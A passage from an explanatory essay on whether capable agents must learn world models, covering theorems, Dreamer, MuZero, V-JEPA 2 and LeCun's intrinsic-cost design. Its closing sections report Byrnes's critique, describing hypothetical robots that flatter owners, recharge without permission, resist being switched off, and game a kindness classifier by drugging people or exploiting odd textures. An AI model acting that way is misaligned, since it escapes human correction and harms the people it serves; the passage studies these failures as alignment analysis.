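Deeper goals made the recovered world model more precise, but they could not extract knowledge that an inexperienced agent didn't have. Every agent failed completely on some goals and so broke the regret bound, yet the recovery method still worked well on average. The researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it, so the experiment tests the recovery method, not whether an agent trained only on rewards would form such a model.

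Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent cannot reach general ability without learning a world model, which removes one of the main attractions of model-free training. They add that the policy contains the information in this model, but that the agent might not use it to plan.

### Short-sighted agents

The conclusion doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states next", and prove that its choices put no limits on any single probability. An observer can never rule out from these choices that all actions have the same effects, in which case every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were.

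This is consistent with the theorem of Harwood and colleagues, in which even a one-step agent holds $n\log_2 m$ bits, because the two results measure different things. Suppose tugging and shaking each have an unknown chance of working, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and we see the robot choose to tug. Tugging might work 90 per cent of the time or one time in a million, as long as shaking is no better, so we can't exclude any value. But our best guess of tugging's chance of working rises from one half to two thirds. Harwood and colleagues count this change in the odds as information, while Richens and colleagues require a guarantee about the value.

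We can learn from a one-step agent only how its actions compare with each other. The goals about 100 shirts are more informative because they involve comparing an action with a number.

### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumed that the agent never acts at random and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that chooses at random has to do better than $\delta = 0.5$. Otherwise it could toss a coin between the two options every time and get at least half of the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing about the world.

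Cifuentes also simplifies the goals by offering the robot a choice between one success and $s$ failures in a row, instead of counting successes. If $p = 0.3$, the robot should prefer three failures to one success, because $0.7^3$ is 0.34, but one success to four failures, because $0.7^4$ is 0.24. Choices between longer runs of each kind narrow down $p$ further.

Under partial observability, the theorem holds even if the agent's sensors show the same blank image in every state. This works because the goals have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually come across as many crumpled shirts as it needs. The agent only has to get the first choice right, and that choice depends only on $p$. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without noticing, since the goals refer to true states that it can't see. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, a blind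 agent could be optimal and know nothing. The proof also leaves open how an agent without working sensors could have found out $p$.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) uses goals about observations, which suits robots with cameras better. In each test, the agent bets on whether it will observe a certain event after a fixed series of actions. Nayebi requires good performance only on average, and proves that the agent must remember whatever it needs for the bets it can win with confidence.

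For example, suppose two shirts look identical from the front, but the robot saw a stain on the back of one earlier. It now has to bet on whether it will see a stain when it turns over the shirt in front of it. The probability of seeing one is 0.9 for the stained shirt and 0.1 for the other. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases will win half of its bets on average, however it bets, while a robot that remembers which shirt had the stain can win 90 per cent. So the memory of a robot that does nearly as well as possible must distinguish the two shirts.

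These simple bets don't reveal the exact probabilities, because a robot bets "yes" whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi estimates them by letting the agent choose between the bet and a lottery with known odds, then varying the odds. With ten different lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05.

### Agents that know their world in pieces

Nayebi points out that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) has a similar theorem for agents that are good at achieving a limited set of intended outcomes. Their policies encode an accurate model of the actions that serve those outcomes, but not necessarily of the rest of the world.

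Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, go further and argue that we should not expect complete knowledge. They prove that a suboptimal policy without memory or randomness will fall below any fixed standard on some goal, provided the goals can be deep enough. They therefore test one transition at a time and certify only those on which the agent performs well.

In one demonstration, an agent had learned part of a 625-square maze. It consistently took near-optimal routes when the researchers placed a key and a door at transitions they had certified, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification. This is realistic, since a capable agent may know one route perfectly and still get lost a few squares away. The method requires the true probability of each transition, or a good estimate, so researchers can use it to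 check an agent in a simulator but not to explore an unknown world.

### Models that predict only what affects value

These theorems concern what an agent must know. A designer can also ask what a world model may safely leave out. Christopher Grimm and colleagues answered this in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They call a model value equivalent to the real world if it gives the same results in the calculations that the agent uses to work out values. If the model predicts rewards correctly, this means that for every state $s$ and action $a$,

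$$\sum_{s'} \tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') = \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

Here $P$ gives the true probabilities of the next state $s'$, $\tilde P$ gives the model's, and $v$ is a value function. Suppose a tug leaves the shirt in one of two heaps with equal probability, and the heaps have values of −90 and −110. A model that always predicts a third heap, with a value of −100, is wrong about every next state but right about the average value, so the agent can plan with it as if it were accurate.

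The model may fail as soon as the goal changes. If the new task is to avoid twisted sleeves, the two real heaps might have values of −20 and −60, and the predicted heap a value of −30. The true average is −40, so the model's estimate is now too high. Burfoot's rabbit was in the same position. While every leaf was safe to eat, a model that treated all leaves as the same could predict value perfectly well.

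We can count the value functions needed to rule out every wrong model. In a world with 100 states, one action in one state has 99 free probabilities, and each value function supplies one equation. One value function therefore leaves 98 probabilities free, and it takes 99 to determine them all, provided that none of the equations follows from the others. Grimm and colleagues show in general that the set of acceptable models shrinks as one adds policies and value functions, until only the true model is left. Even an agent with one reward needs more than one value function, because it has to predict the value of each policy it compares when planning.

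Value equivalence gives a designer a different rule from LeCun's for what to ignore. A value-equivalent model can drop anything that makes no difference to the return, including predictable details that LeCun's encoder would keep, such as the pattern on the kitchen tiles. This leaves a robot with one permanent job less to learn, but it discards too much if the robot's owner may one day ask it to match a broken tile.

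### Preparing for every reward

An agent that doesn't yet know its goal can't use this shortcut. Chi Jin and colleagues studied this problem in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their agent first explores without any reward. It must then be able to produce a good policy for any reward function it is given, without further experience.

Leaving out factors that depend on the length of an episode and some logarithms, the number of episodes needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return is in proportion to

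$$\frac{nm}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{for one known reward,}\qquad \frac{n^2m}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{for every possible reward.}$$

Preparing for every reward therefore takes about $n$ times as much experience as preparing for one, or 100 times as much in a world with 100 states. Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid this extra factor of $n$ in the worst case. The reasoning is similar to the count of value functions above. An agent preparing for one reward has to estimate roughly one average for each action in each state, while an agent preparing for all rewards has to estimate the whole distribution over the 100 possible next states.

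The agent explores without rewards from outside, but it still learns its way around by pursuing rewards that the algorithm creates. For each state in turn, the algorithm creates a temporary reward for reaching that state and uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find a policy that gets there. It then combines these policies to collect data from all over the world, and builds a model from the data. It can neglect states that are very hard to reach, since they contribute little to the return under any reward of limited size.

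The hundredfold increase is what an agent needs to prepare for any possible reward, including absurd ones. If the designer can list the possible rewards in advance, the amount of experience needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length of the list. A general-purpose robot may therefore be able to gather enough experience to prepare for a thousand known chores, even if it could not gather enough for every conceivable chore.

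### Choosing a learning target

An agent can learn more than one reward requires without learning everything that every possible reward would require, so its designer has to decide what is worth learning. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), by Xiuyuan Lu, Benjamin Van Roy and colleagues, makes this decision an explicit part of designing an agent. The designer chooses a learning target, which is the information the agent should try to acquire. The target might be the optimal policy, a policy that is good enough, or a model of some part of the world.

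An agent might have a million levers, each of which gives a fixed reward drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. If its target is the best lever, it needs about 20 bits to identify that lever and has to try nearly all of them to be sure. If its target is the first lever that gives more than 0.99, it needs only about 8 bits and will find the lever after 100 attempts on average. With the second target, the agent gets about 0.005 less reward per pull, so that target is better unless the agent will pull levers for a very long time.

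Van Roy and colleagues analyse such trade-offs with the information ratio. At each step, the agent expects to lose some reward compared with acting on its target. The ratio is the square of that expected loss divided by the number of bits the agent expects to learn about the target. In the simplest case, if the ratio never exceeds $\Gamma$ and the target contains $H$ bits, the agent's total expected loss over $T$ steps is at most $\sqrt{\Gamma H T}$. A target with a quarter of the bits therefore halves this limit, if the ratio stays the same. But a smaller target may lead to worse decisions once the agent has learned it, and the designer has to add that loss to the total.

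Advocates of reward-only training have chosen a small target, a policy for one reward, while LeCun has chosen a huge one, a model of everything predictable. The best target depends on what the agent will have to do later and how much experience it can gather, so neither is right for every agent.

### What one reward and many goals can specify

One reward can specify which facts an agent needs, but those facts cover only a tiny part of the world. In the world with 100 states, each additional reward adds at most 200 bits. Learning even one bit about each of the 39,600 probabilities would therefore require the optimal policies for at least 198 different rewards.

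The goals that Richens and colleagues use can specify the whole world, but adding more ordinary rewards would not be enough to express them. For example, a robot that must flatten at most 30 of 100 shirts has to keep count. As with sorting shirts and towels, a Markov reward can express such a goal only if the state includes what the robot has done so far.

Silver and colleagues therefore have good grounds for saying that an agent must acquire the knowledge its reward depends on. The theorems give no reason to expect even a perfect agent with one fixed reward to learn much more than that. An agent may still learn more than it needs, especially if its designers also train it to predict. Designers who want a robot that can take on unforeseen tasks have to provide that training or a wide enough range of goals, because the robot could earn the maximum reward on its original task without the extra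 knowledge.

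## Experiments that train agents on prediction, on reward, or on both

Many agents learn from prediction and reward at the same time. The most direct test of LeCun's claim that most learning comes from prediction is to block one of the two and measure how much worse the agent performs.

### Blocking one signal in Dreamer

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning agent with a world model. An encoder turns each image into a compact representation. The world model predicts the next representation, the reward and whether the episode will continue, and it also reconstructs the original image. A policy and a critic then learn from short sequences that the world model generates, rather than from the real environment.

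DreamerV3 matched or beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, using one fixed configuration. It also learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. This requires finding or making a series of 12 items, which takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. In all ten training runs, DreamerV3 found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time.

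"Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models" tested two altered versions of DreamerV3 on 14 tasks. In one, the agent's representation was not trained on errors in predicting reward and value, and in the other it was not trained on errors in reconstructing the image. The paper found that DreamerV3's performance depends mainly on learning from image reconstruction.

They show this result as learning curves. An earlier version of the agent, DreamerV2, provides clearer numbers, because Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020), in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, ran a similar experiment on 55 Atari games. A score of 0 means random play, and 1 means the level of a professional gamer:

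| What shapes the representation | Median score | Games better than with both | Games worse | Games within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and rewards | 1.64 | – | – | – |
| Images only | 1.68 | 15 | 22 | 18 |
| Rewards only | 0.04 | 3 | 51 | 1 |

Without the images, the agent played little better than chance on a typical game. Removing the rewards hardly changed the median score. It lowered the mean from 11.33 to 6.18, but a few games in which the professional did badly largely determine the mean.

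This strongly supports LeCun's view of how an agent learns to interpret what it sees. But in every version, the policy and critic still learned from predicted rewards.

The bottom row of the table also makes reward look weaker than it is. DreamerV2's critic never affects the representation, so with the images blocked, the representation could learn only from immediate rewards and the ends of episodes. The DreamerV3 experiment is fairer because it also let the representation learn from value predictions, which are informative even when the next reward is far away.

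Training a model to reconstruct images also has a weakness. DreamerV2 did worse than ordinary model-free agents on Video Pinball, where the ball is a single pixel. The researchers suspect that training did little to make the world model represent the ball, because leaving it out of the reconstructed image barely increases the error. LeCun usually objects that predicting pixels makes a model waste capacity on irrelevant details like fluttering leaves, but in this case it may have left the model with a poor representation of the ball, which is essential to the game.

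Dreamer is therefore better evidence for learning by prediction in general than for LeCun's version, which predicts abstract descriptions. Until recently, Dreamer-like agents that didn't redraw images did consistently worse on difficult benchmarks. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) introduces Dreamer-CDP, which replaces redrawing with a prediction in the style of LeCun's JEPA, and reports that this closes the gap. If the result holds on many tasks, an agent can benefit from prediction without redrawing every pixel.

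### MuZero and the amount of data

Another agent, MuZero, shows that reward can teach a useful world model if there is enough of it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes how MuZero's world model learns to predict only the reward, the value and the move that a search would recommend. Because the model never has to reconstruct the screen, its internal state can leave out anything that doesn't affect play, much as a value-equivalent model can.

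MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, which AlphaZero had. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of a human tester's. It used 20 billion frames of experience, or more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. A version that reuses old games more thoroughly reached 731 per cent with 200 million frames, compared with 431 per cent for the best model-free agent with that much data. DreamerV3 has since outperformed MuZero on Atari with a fraction of the computing.

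MuZero gets more out of its rewards than a simple policy gradient would. Before each move, it searches through possible futures in its world model, using 50 simulations in Atari games and 800 in board games. The search usually finds a better move than the policy would have chosen, and the policy then learns to predict that move. This turns occasional rewards into a detailed training target at every step. In an experiment on Ms. Pac-Man, a version of the agent trained with Q-learning instead learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

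Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, trained an agent on only two hours of play. They argue that reward, value and policy targets can't teach a world model in so little time, because rewards are single numbers and often sparse, and early value estimates are noisy. Their agent, EfficientZero, is MuZero with three changes, the most important of which is a self-supervised loss. The world model predicts the next internal state, the encoder processes the image that actually arrives, and training pulls the prediction towards the encoder's output. This target has at least a few hundred dimensions, compared with one for the reward.

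They tested the agent on 26 Atari games, again with 0 for random play and 1 for a human:

| Agent, after two hours of play | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| EfficientZero without the self-supervised loss | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |

Removing the self-supervised loss cut the median score by more than two thirds. Removing either of the other changes, which improve the estimates of future reward, lowered performance less and left the mean score at about 1.5.

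To see what an agent missed without the self-supervised loss, the researchers also trained a separate network to redraw the screen from the agent's internal states. This network could redraw the current screen well whether or not the agent had trained with that loss, but it could redraw predicted screens only if the agent had. An agent trained only on reward, value and policy still encoded the current screen, but its predictions a few steps ahead no longer matched anything the encoder would produce.

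In a smaller study, *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025) also found that removing a similar loss from a self-supervised world model significantly reduced performance on four of five Atari games, the exception being Kung Fu Master. Ye and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which such a loss had mixed effects, but its two environments gave the agent a few numbers instead of images. Prediction may help less when the observations are already simple.

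MuZero used 50,000 times as much experience as EfficientZero to get its best Atari results. With that much data, an agent can do without a prediction loss, although Ye and colleagues found that the loss still speeds up training. With two hours of experience, adding the loss raises the agent's score on the median game from well below a human's to slightly above it. The small-data result is the relevant one for LeCun's argument, because he cares about trials in the real world, where ten years of practice per task is infeasible. However, EfficientZero chose every action to earn reward, so the result is about adding prediction to reinforcement learning.

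### Robots that plan towards a picture

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, is the largest test so far of the design he proposed in 2022. It trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the encoder predict abstract descriptions of what was missing. The encoder learned how scenes change, but not how a robot's actions change them.

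They then froze the encoder and trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with the arm's movements. This network predicts the description of the next frame from the description of the current frame and an action. The recordings included successes and failures, but the researchers did not label them as such or use any rewards.

To give the robot a task, a person shows it a picture of the desired result. The robot looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

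$$\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $z$ describes the current image, $s$ is the position of the arm and gripper, $P$ is the predicted description after the actions $a_1$ to $a_T$, and $z_g$ describes the picture of the goal. As in LeCun's proposal, the robot makes a new plan after each action.

The researchers installed the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It moved the gripper to within 4 centimetres of a target and succeeded in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere else.

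This is good evidence that an agent can learn to handle objects without reward, but several details limit what follows from it:

- People had operated the arm in the recordings by remote control, so most of the data already showed purposeful movement. An arm that had waved about at random would have taught the model much less about gripping.
- For picking and placing, a person supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The robot also switched between pictures on a fixed schedule. Breaking a task into steps is the job LeCun assigns to the configurator, so this part of his design remains untested.
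- The planner searched with the cross-entropy method instead of following gradients. The researchers did find that the cost changed smoothly with the action and was lowest near the correct one, which should make gradient planning easier.

The V-JEPA 2 paper compares the model with a robot trained by imitation and with a planner based on a video generator. Neither baseline learned from rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have done better or worse with the same 62 hours of robot video.

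### When planning loses to reinforcement learning

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), again including LeCun, made a similar comparison in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They trained a JEPA-style planner and five model-free methods on the same recordings, which contained observations and actions but no rewards.

Reinforcement learning can use such data by creating its own rewards. If a recorded agent happened to reach a corner, the learner can treat that corner as the goal and learn which actions led there. Four of the methods learn to reach goals in roughly this way, though one of them only imitates the recorded actions. The fifth, HILP, learns a kind of map in which the distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them. It then learns a policy for moving across the map in any direction.

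The main task was to move a dot from one room to another through a single door. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts after training on 3 million recorded steps:

| Method | Good data | Data in which nobody uses the door |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA-style planner | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| The other four methods | 86.0 to 96.4 | 8.4 to 26.3 |

With plentiful, good data, the planner came last. Sobal and colleagues suggest that this is because it learns only how the world responds to actions. A method that learns a policy can also benefit from the good policy in a recording of someone walking efficiently to the door. HILP won easily even when no recording showed anyone going through the door.

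The planner did better when conditions were less favourable. With only a few thousand recorded steps, it succeeded almost half the time and beat the model-free methods. In another version of the task, the dot had to escape from a pursuer. The planner needed no retraining for this, because reversing the sign of its cost made it maximise the distance instead of minimising it. It escaped more often than HILP.

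The planner's clearest advantage was in unfamiliar mazes. Every method reached 100 per cent success when the maze stayed the same. After training on five layouts, the planner still found its way through new ones, while the other methods failed, and did worse the more the new layouts differed from the old. A policy learned in one maze includes actions that are wrong in another, such as turning left where a wall used to be, but the rules for how a dot moves and stops at walls stay the same.

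This supports the view that a world model is most valuable to an agent that will face tasks its designers didn't foresee. It is much weaker evidence about the value of reward, since none of the methods received any external reward. The planner was about 100 times slower to run. Moving a dot is also far simpler than folding a shirt, and Sobal and colleagues say they don't know whether the results would carry over to physical robots.

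Reward and recorded data also combine well. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) present Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. The agent learns general knowledge from video, then uses reinforcement learning inside the resulting world model. They report that it was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recordings. LeCun would replace the reinforcement learning with planning, mainly to avoid slow and dangerous trials in the real world, but Dreamer 4 already avoids those trials.

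### A driving policy that exploited its world model

An agent that learns only from recordings can't check its predictions. LeCun encountered this problem three years before his position paper. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) trained a simulated car on 45 minutes of video from cameras above a Californian motorway. The video contained 5,596 cars and about 2 million steps.

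Researchers trained a world model to predict the traffic around a car from the car's acceleration and steering. They then wrote a cost with two differentiable terms, one for getting too close to other cars and one for overlapping the lane markings. They ran the policy inside the world model for many steps, added up the cost, and used its gradient to adjust the policy. The policy never drove during training, and it received no rewards.

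The policy crashed or left the road every time in the test, after an average of 15 metres, although it drove almost perfectly according to its own prediction. A car that only held its speed and direction travelled 87 metres and completed 16 per cent of its trips.

The world model was reliable only in situations like those in the video, where people drove sensibly. Elsewhere its predictions were arbitrary, and some happened to have a low cost. Gradient descent lowers the predicted cost even where the prediction is wrong, so it led the policy towards these errors. Such errors persist when the training data is a fixed set of recordings, whereas an agent that can try things out will correct them, because it visits the situations that seem promising, finds that they aren't, and updates its model.

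The researchers' solution was to make uncertainty itself costly. They trained the policy to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[C(\hat s_{t+i}) + \lambda\, U(\hat s_{t+i})\right]$$

where $\hat s_{t+i}$ is the predicted state $i$ steps ahead, $C$ is the driving cost, $U$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets how much uncertainty matters. To measure $U$, they made the same prediction several times, each time switching off a different random selection of units in the network, and added up the variances of the results. In ordinary traffic, the predictions agree because training has fitted all of them to the same data. In strange situations, nothing makes them agree.

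| Policy | Predicted driving cost | Uncertainty | Distance (metres) | Trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the uncertainty cost | 0.05 | 1,081.2 | 14.9 | 0% |
| With the uncertainty cost | 0.13 | 0.4 | 168.8 | 73.5% |

The better policy had a higher predicted driving cost (0.13) than the policy that crashed (0.05). On these averages, even a weight on uncertainty as small as $\lambda = 0.0001$ would have been enough to choose correctly, because it raises the total cost of the policy that crashed to about 0.16 and leaves the other at 0.13.

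An agent trained to imitate the human drivers one step at a time completed only 7 per cent of trips, so the world model and cost together helped a great deal. But even with them, the agent failed on more than a quarter of trips, in traffic that people had driven through without a collision. The test may have caused some of these failures, because the other cars replayed their recorded routes and never braked or moved aside for the simulated one.

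The experiment qualifies LeCun's argument for a known, differentiable cost. The agent had exact gradients of the cost function, but they didn't help until the researchers added a cost for uncertainty in the world model's predictions. Agrawal and colleagues later found the same weakness in gradient planning. The uncertainty cost also has a drawback, which is that it keeps the agent close to what it has already seen. Training a car this way discourages unusual manoeuvres, even when one would prevent a crash.

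### Language agents that predict what their actions will do

A language model that uses websites or other software faces the same choice of training signals. It writes an action, such as a click or a command, and receives an observation, such as a new page or an error message. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that a policy and a world model both make predictions about this exchange:

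$$\text{policy: } p(a_t \mid h_t, g) \qquad\qquad \text{world model: } p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history so far, $g$ is the task, $a_t$ is the next action and $o_{t+1}$ is the observation that follows. If the whole exchange is text, one network can learn both by predicting the next token. It learns to act by predicting the tokens in actions, and it learns what actions do by predicting the tokens in observations. Developers often train agents only on the actions, so the agents miss what they could learn from predicting observations.

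Kai Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to recover that information in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*. At each point in an expert demonstration, the agent also tried some actions of its own and recorded what happened. On a shopping site, for example, it might enter an expired discount code and get an error message. Demonstrations that contain only correct purchases would never include that message.

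Two methods used these recordings. The first trained the model to predict the observation that followed each action, then trained it on the demonstrations. In the second, the model compared the results of its own actions with the result of the expert's, wrote an explanation of why the expert's choice was better, and learned from that explanation. Neither method needs a reward, which is useful on websites that give no reliable sign of whether the agent has done what the user wanted.

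Both methods improved on imitation alone across eight environments, and the agents also did better on tasks unlike those in training. In environments where a computer could check success, reinforcement learning worked better when it started from these agents than from agents trained only on demonstrations. But the agents also learned from expert examples, and they were built on models already trained on a great deal of text about websites and error messages. We don't know how much an agent without that background would learn from predicting the results of its own clicks.

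## Who writes the intrinsic cost function, and in what terms

In LeCun's design, the intrinsic cost determines which predicted outcomes the agent prefers. Because training never changes this function, somebody has to write it in advance, using only quantities the agent can measure or recognise.

### Pain, hunger and company

LeCun's position paper has no formula for the intrinsic cost, but it suggests many things that could go into one:

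| Drive | LeCun's examples | How a robot might measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Pain and fear | Overloaded joints; dangerous heat, chemicals or electricity | Force, temperature and other sensors |
| Hunger | A low battery; excessive power use | A power meter |
| Basic skills | Standing up and walking | Balance and joint sensors |
| Curiosity | New situations; actions with a visible effect | Errors in the world model's predictions |
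| Company | Being near people, interacting with them, receiving praise | Unclear |
| Empathy | Other people's joy (low cost) and pain (high cost) | Unclear |

An engineer could write the terms for pain and hunger quickly, because they depend on the state of the robot's own body, which ordinary sensors measure. The terms for company and empathy depend on recognising people and their feelings, which no sensor does directly.

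LeCun wants the function to stay fixed, with no changes from learning or from outside. That protects it from tampering but also preserves any mistakes its author made.

### Guardrails

LeCun later called his design "objective-driven AI" and put more emphasis on its safety terms, the guardrails. These apply to every state the agent expects to pass through, and at every level of its planning. In an example from LeCun's Harvard lecture, a person in New York plans a trip to Paris, which requires getting to the airport and, before that, going down to the street. A guardrail on the trip as a whole wouldn't stop the traveller from stepping in front of a taxi, so each level needs its own guardrails.

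In a 2023 lecture at MIT, LeCun applied the idea to chatbots. The system would plan the content of an answer by minimising costs for faults such as factual error and toxicity, then put it into words. He expected this to make fine-tuning on human feedback unnecessary, and wrote that minimising the costs "gives guarantees". It guarantees at most that the answer scores well on those cost functions. Nobody has a formula for toxicity, so its cost function would probably be a classifier trained on people's ratings, in which case the system would still depend on human feedback.

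In August 2025, after Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI systems maternal instincts, LeCun called this a simplified version of his own proposal. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital for keeping AI under human control* quotes his post, which names submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails. He also wanted many simple guardrails, and The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives his examples, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

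The knife rule is easy to write down. Let $d$ be the distance in metres to the nearest person, $v$ the speed of the arm in metres per second, and $k$ a danger factor of 1 for an empty hand and 10 for a hand with a knife. A possible guardrail is

$$G = k\,v\,\max(0,\,1-d)$$

The cost term for an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second, half a metre from someone, is 0.25 if the arm is empty and 2.5 if it holds a knife. Beyond one metre the term is zero, so the robot can chop onions without penalty when everyone is farther away than that. The 2022 paper's version assigns a high cost whenever the robot wields a dangerous tool, which would have discouraged chopping onions even with nobody nearby.

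The hard part is computing $d$, which requires finding the people, including a child behind a tablecloth. Engineers can at least measure how often this detection fails. But a good world model may not be enough. *JEPA-Shield* (2026), which adds explicit checks of physical constraints to a planner with a JEPA-style world model, concludes that useful visual predictions and reliable evaluation of constraints are separate requirements.

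There is no comparable formula for submission to humans. Anyone writing one would have to decide whom the robot obeys when two people disagree, and whether an order counts if the robot talked someone into giving it.

LeCun has kept to this plan. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) again describes an agent that searches for actions to complete a task "subject to safety guardrails". His new company, AMI Labs, uses the same phrase in its public statement and aims for "controllable and safe" systems, but the statement doesn't specify the guardrails.

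The costs in his group's planning experiments are much simpler. The planner he showed at Brown minimises the distance between the predicted final state and a target state, as the V-JEPA 2 robot does. The distance measure has to be chosen with some care, because two points on either side of a wall can look close together but be a long walk apart. In *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026) trained the abstract descriptions so that the distance between two states approximates the cost of getting from one to the other. This significantly improved planning on simple control tasks. A distance to a target specifies the agent's current task but includes no drives or guardrails.

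### Why a hungry robot might want control

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the most detailed criticism of the intrinsic cost in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He argues that several of the listed drives would set the agent against human control, and that nobody knows how to write the drives meant to make it kind.

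Suppose the cost rises as the battery runs down. A robot that can predict people's behaviour may foresee that its owner will sometimes refuse to recharge it. It can lower its expected cost by flattering the owner, or lower it further by arranging to recharge itself without asking anyone. Similarly, a robot that avoids pain has a reason to make itself impossible for people to damage, and a curious one to make sure nobody can keep it away from interesting things.

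This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay switched on, acquire resources and prevent others from changing what it wants. Byrnes cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead.

The argument depends on how much the agent can foresee and do. A robot vacuum cleaner already avoids "hunger", meaning a low battery, just by driving to its dock. But LeCun wants agents that understand the world and plan far ahead, and those abilities would let a robot see its owner as an obstacle.

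Byrnes argues that leaving hunger, pain and curiosity out of the intrinsic cost function would not stop an agent from having a reason to avoid being switched off, because useful goals also create one. An agent that wants to design a better solar cell, for example, does better if nobody can switch it off. Byrnes adds that an agent may need curiosity to learn at all.

Treating an agent well won't reliably make it kind if its only motives are selfish drives such as hunger and pain. People have these drives and can still be excellent colleagues, but Byrnes argues that they also have other motives, such as friendship and respect for norms. Kindness towards a sociopath, who also gets hungry, doesn't reliably produce kindness in return. An agent with only selfish motives will cooperate only while it benefits, so lasting cooperation would depend mostly on the social terms in the cost. Even if those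 terms worked, the agent would have conflicting selfish and kind drives, as people do, and nothing in the design ensures that it would act on the kind ones.

### A classifier for kindness

LeCun's paper describes the social drives in a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how an engineer would build them. In his version, a robot records video while moving at random. People then rate the frames from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether the robot is interacting with humans and whether anyone nearby is in pain. Each frame's score is a weighted sum of its ratings, with a negative weight for pain. The engineer trains a neural network to predict the score for any frame, freezes the network, and uses its output, with the sign reversed, as part of the intrinsic cost.

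Now suppose the robot straps people into beds and gives them endless heroin, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it. The table compares this with an ordinary visit from friends, using equal weights and invented ratings for the visit:

| Question | Friends visit | Heroin drip |
|---|---|---|
| Am I interacting with humans? | 8 | 10 |
| Are nearby humans experiencing joy? | 6 | 10 |
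| Am I in the company of humans? | 9 | 10 |
| Is a human praising me? | 2 | 10 |
| Is a human in pain? (subtracted) | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | **24** | **39** |

The heroin drip gets the highest score that the questions allow. The fault is in the questions, because an honest rater might give the same answers as a network that makes no mistakes. Byrnes uses heroin as one example of the countless strange situations in which the score would be badly wrong, not as a specific prediction.

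Better questions would help. A commenter on the post suggested asking how people today, properly informed and free from manipulation, would judge the outcome. Byrnes agrees that the paper's phrases are easy to improve, but he doubts that anyone has a version good enough to give strong reason to trust the agent.

### Two functions that have to generalise

Even with perfect questions, two learned functions would have to work in situations unlike any they were trained on. The frozen classifier would have to extend people's ratings to scenes no rater saw, and the critic would have to extend the costs the agent has encountered so far to plans nobody has tried.

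Byrnes gives an example of each. In the first, a robot might find that films of happy people lower its cost, because the classifier doesn't distinguish a film from a room. It might then start editing its own films and discover that a certain odd texture gives an absurdly good score. In the second, an agent that can invent new technology considers actions that would change the world in unprecedented ways, and the critic happens to rate one of them far too favourably, so it looks to the agent like a brilliant solution.

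If the planner considered only ordinary plans, rare errors might not matter much. But the planner's job is to find the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and a plan can get a low prediction by being good or by being overrated. Suppose it compares 1,000 familiar plans and 1,000 strange ones. The familiar plans have a true cost of 10, and the predictions for them have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The strange plans are worse, with a true cost of 15, but the functions know little about them, so the errors have a standard deviation of 3. If the errors follow a bell curve and are independent, the results are on average:

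| Plans | True cost | Lowest predicted cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar plans | 10 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 strange plans | 15 | 5.3 |

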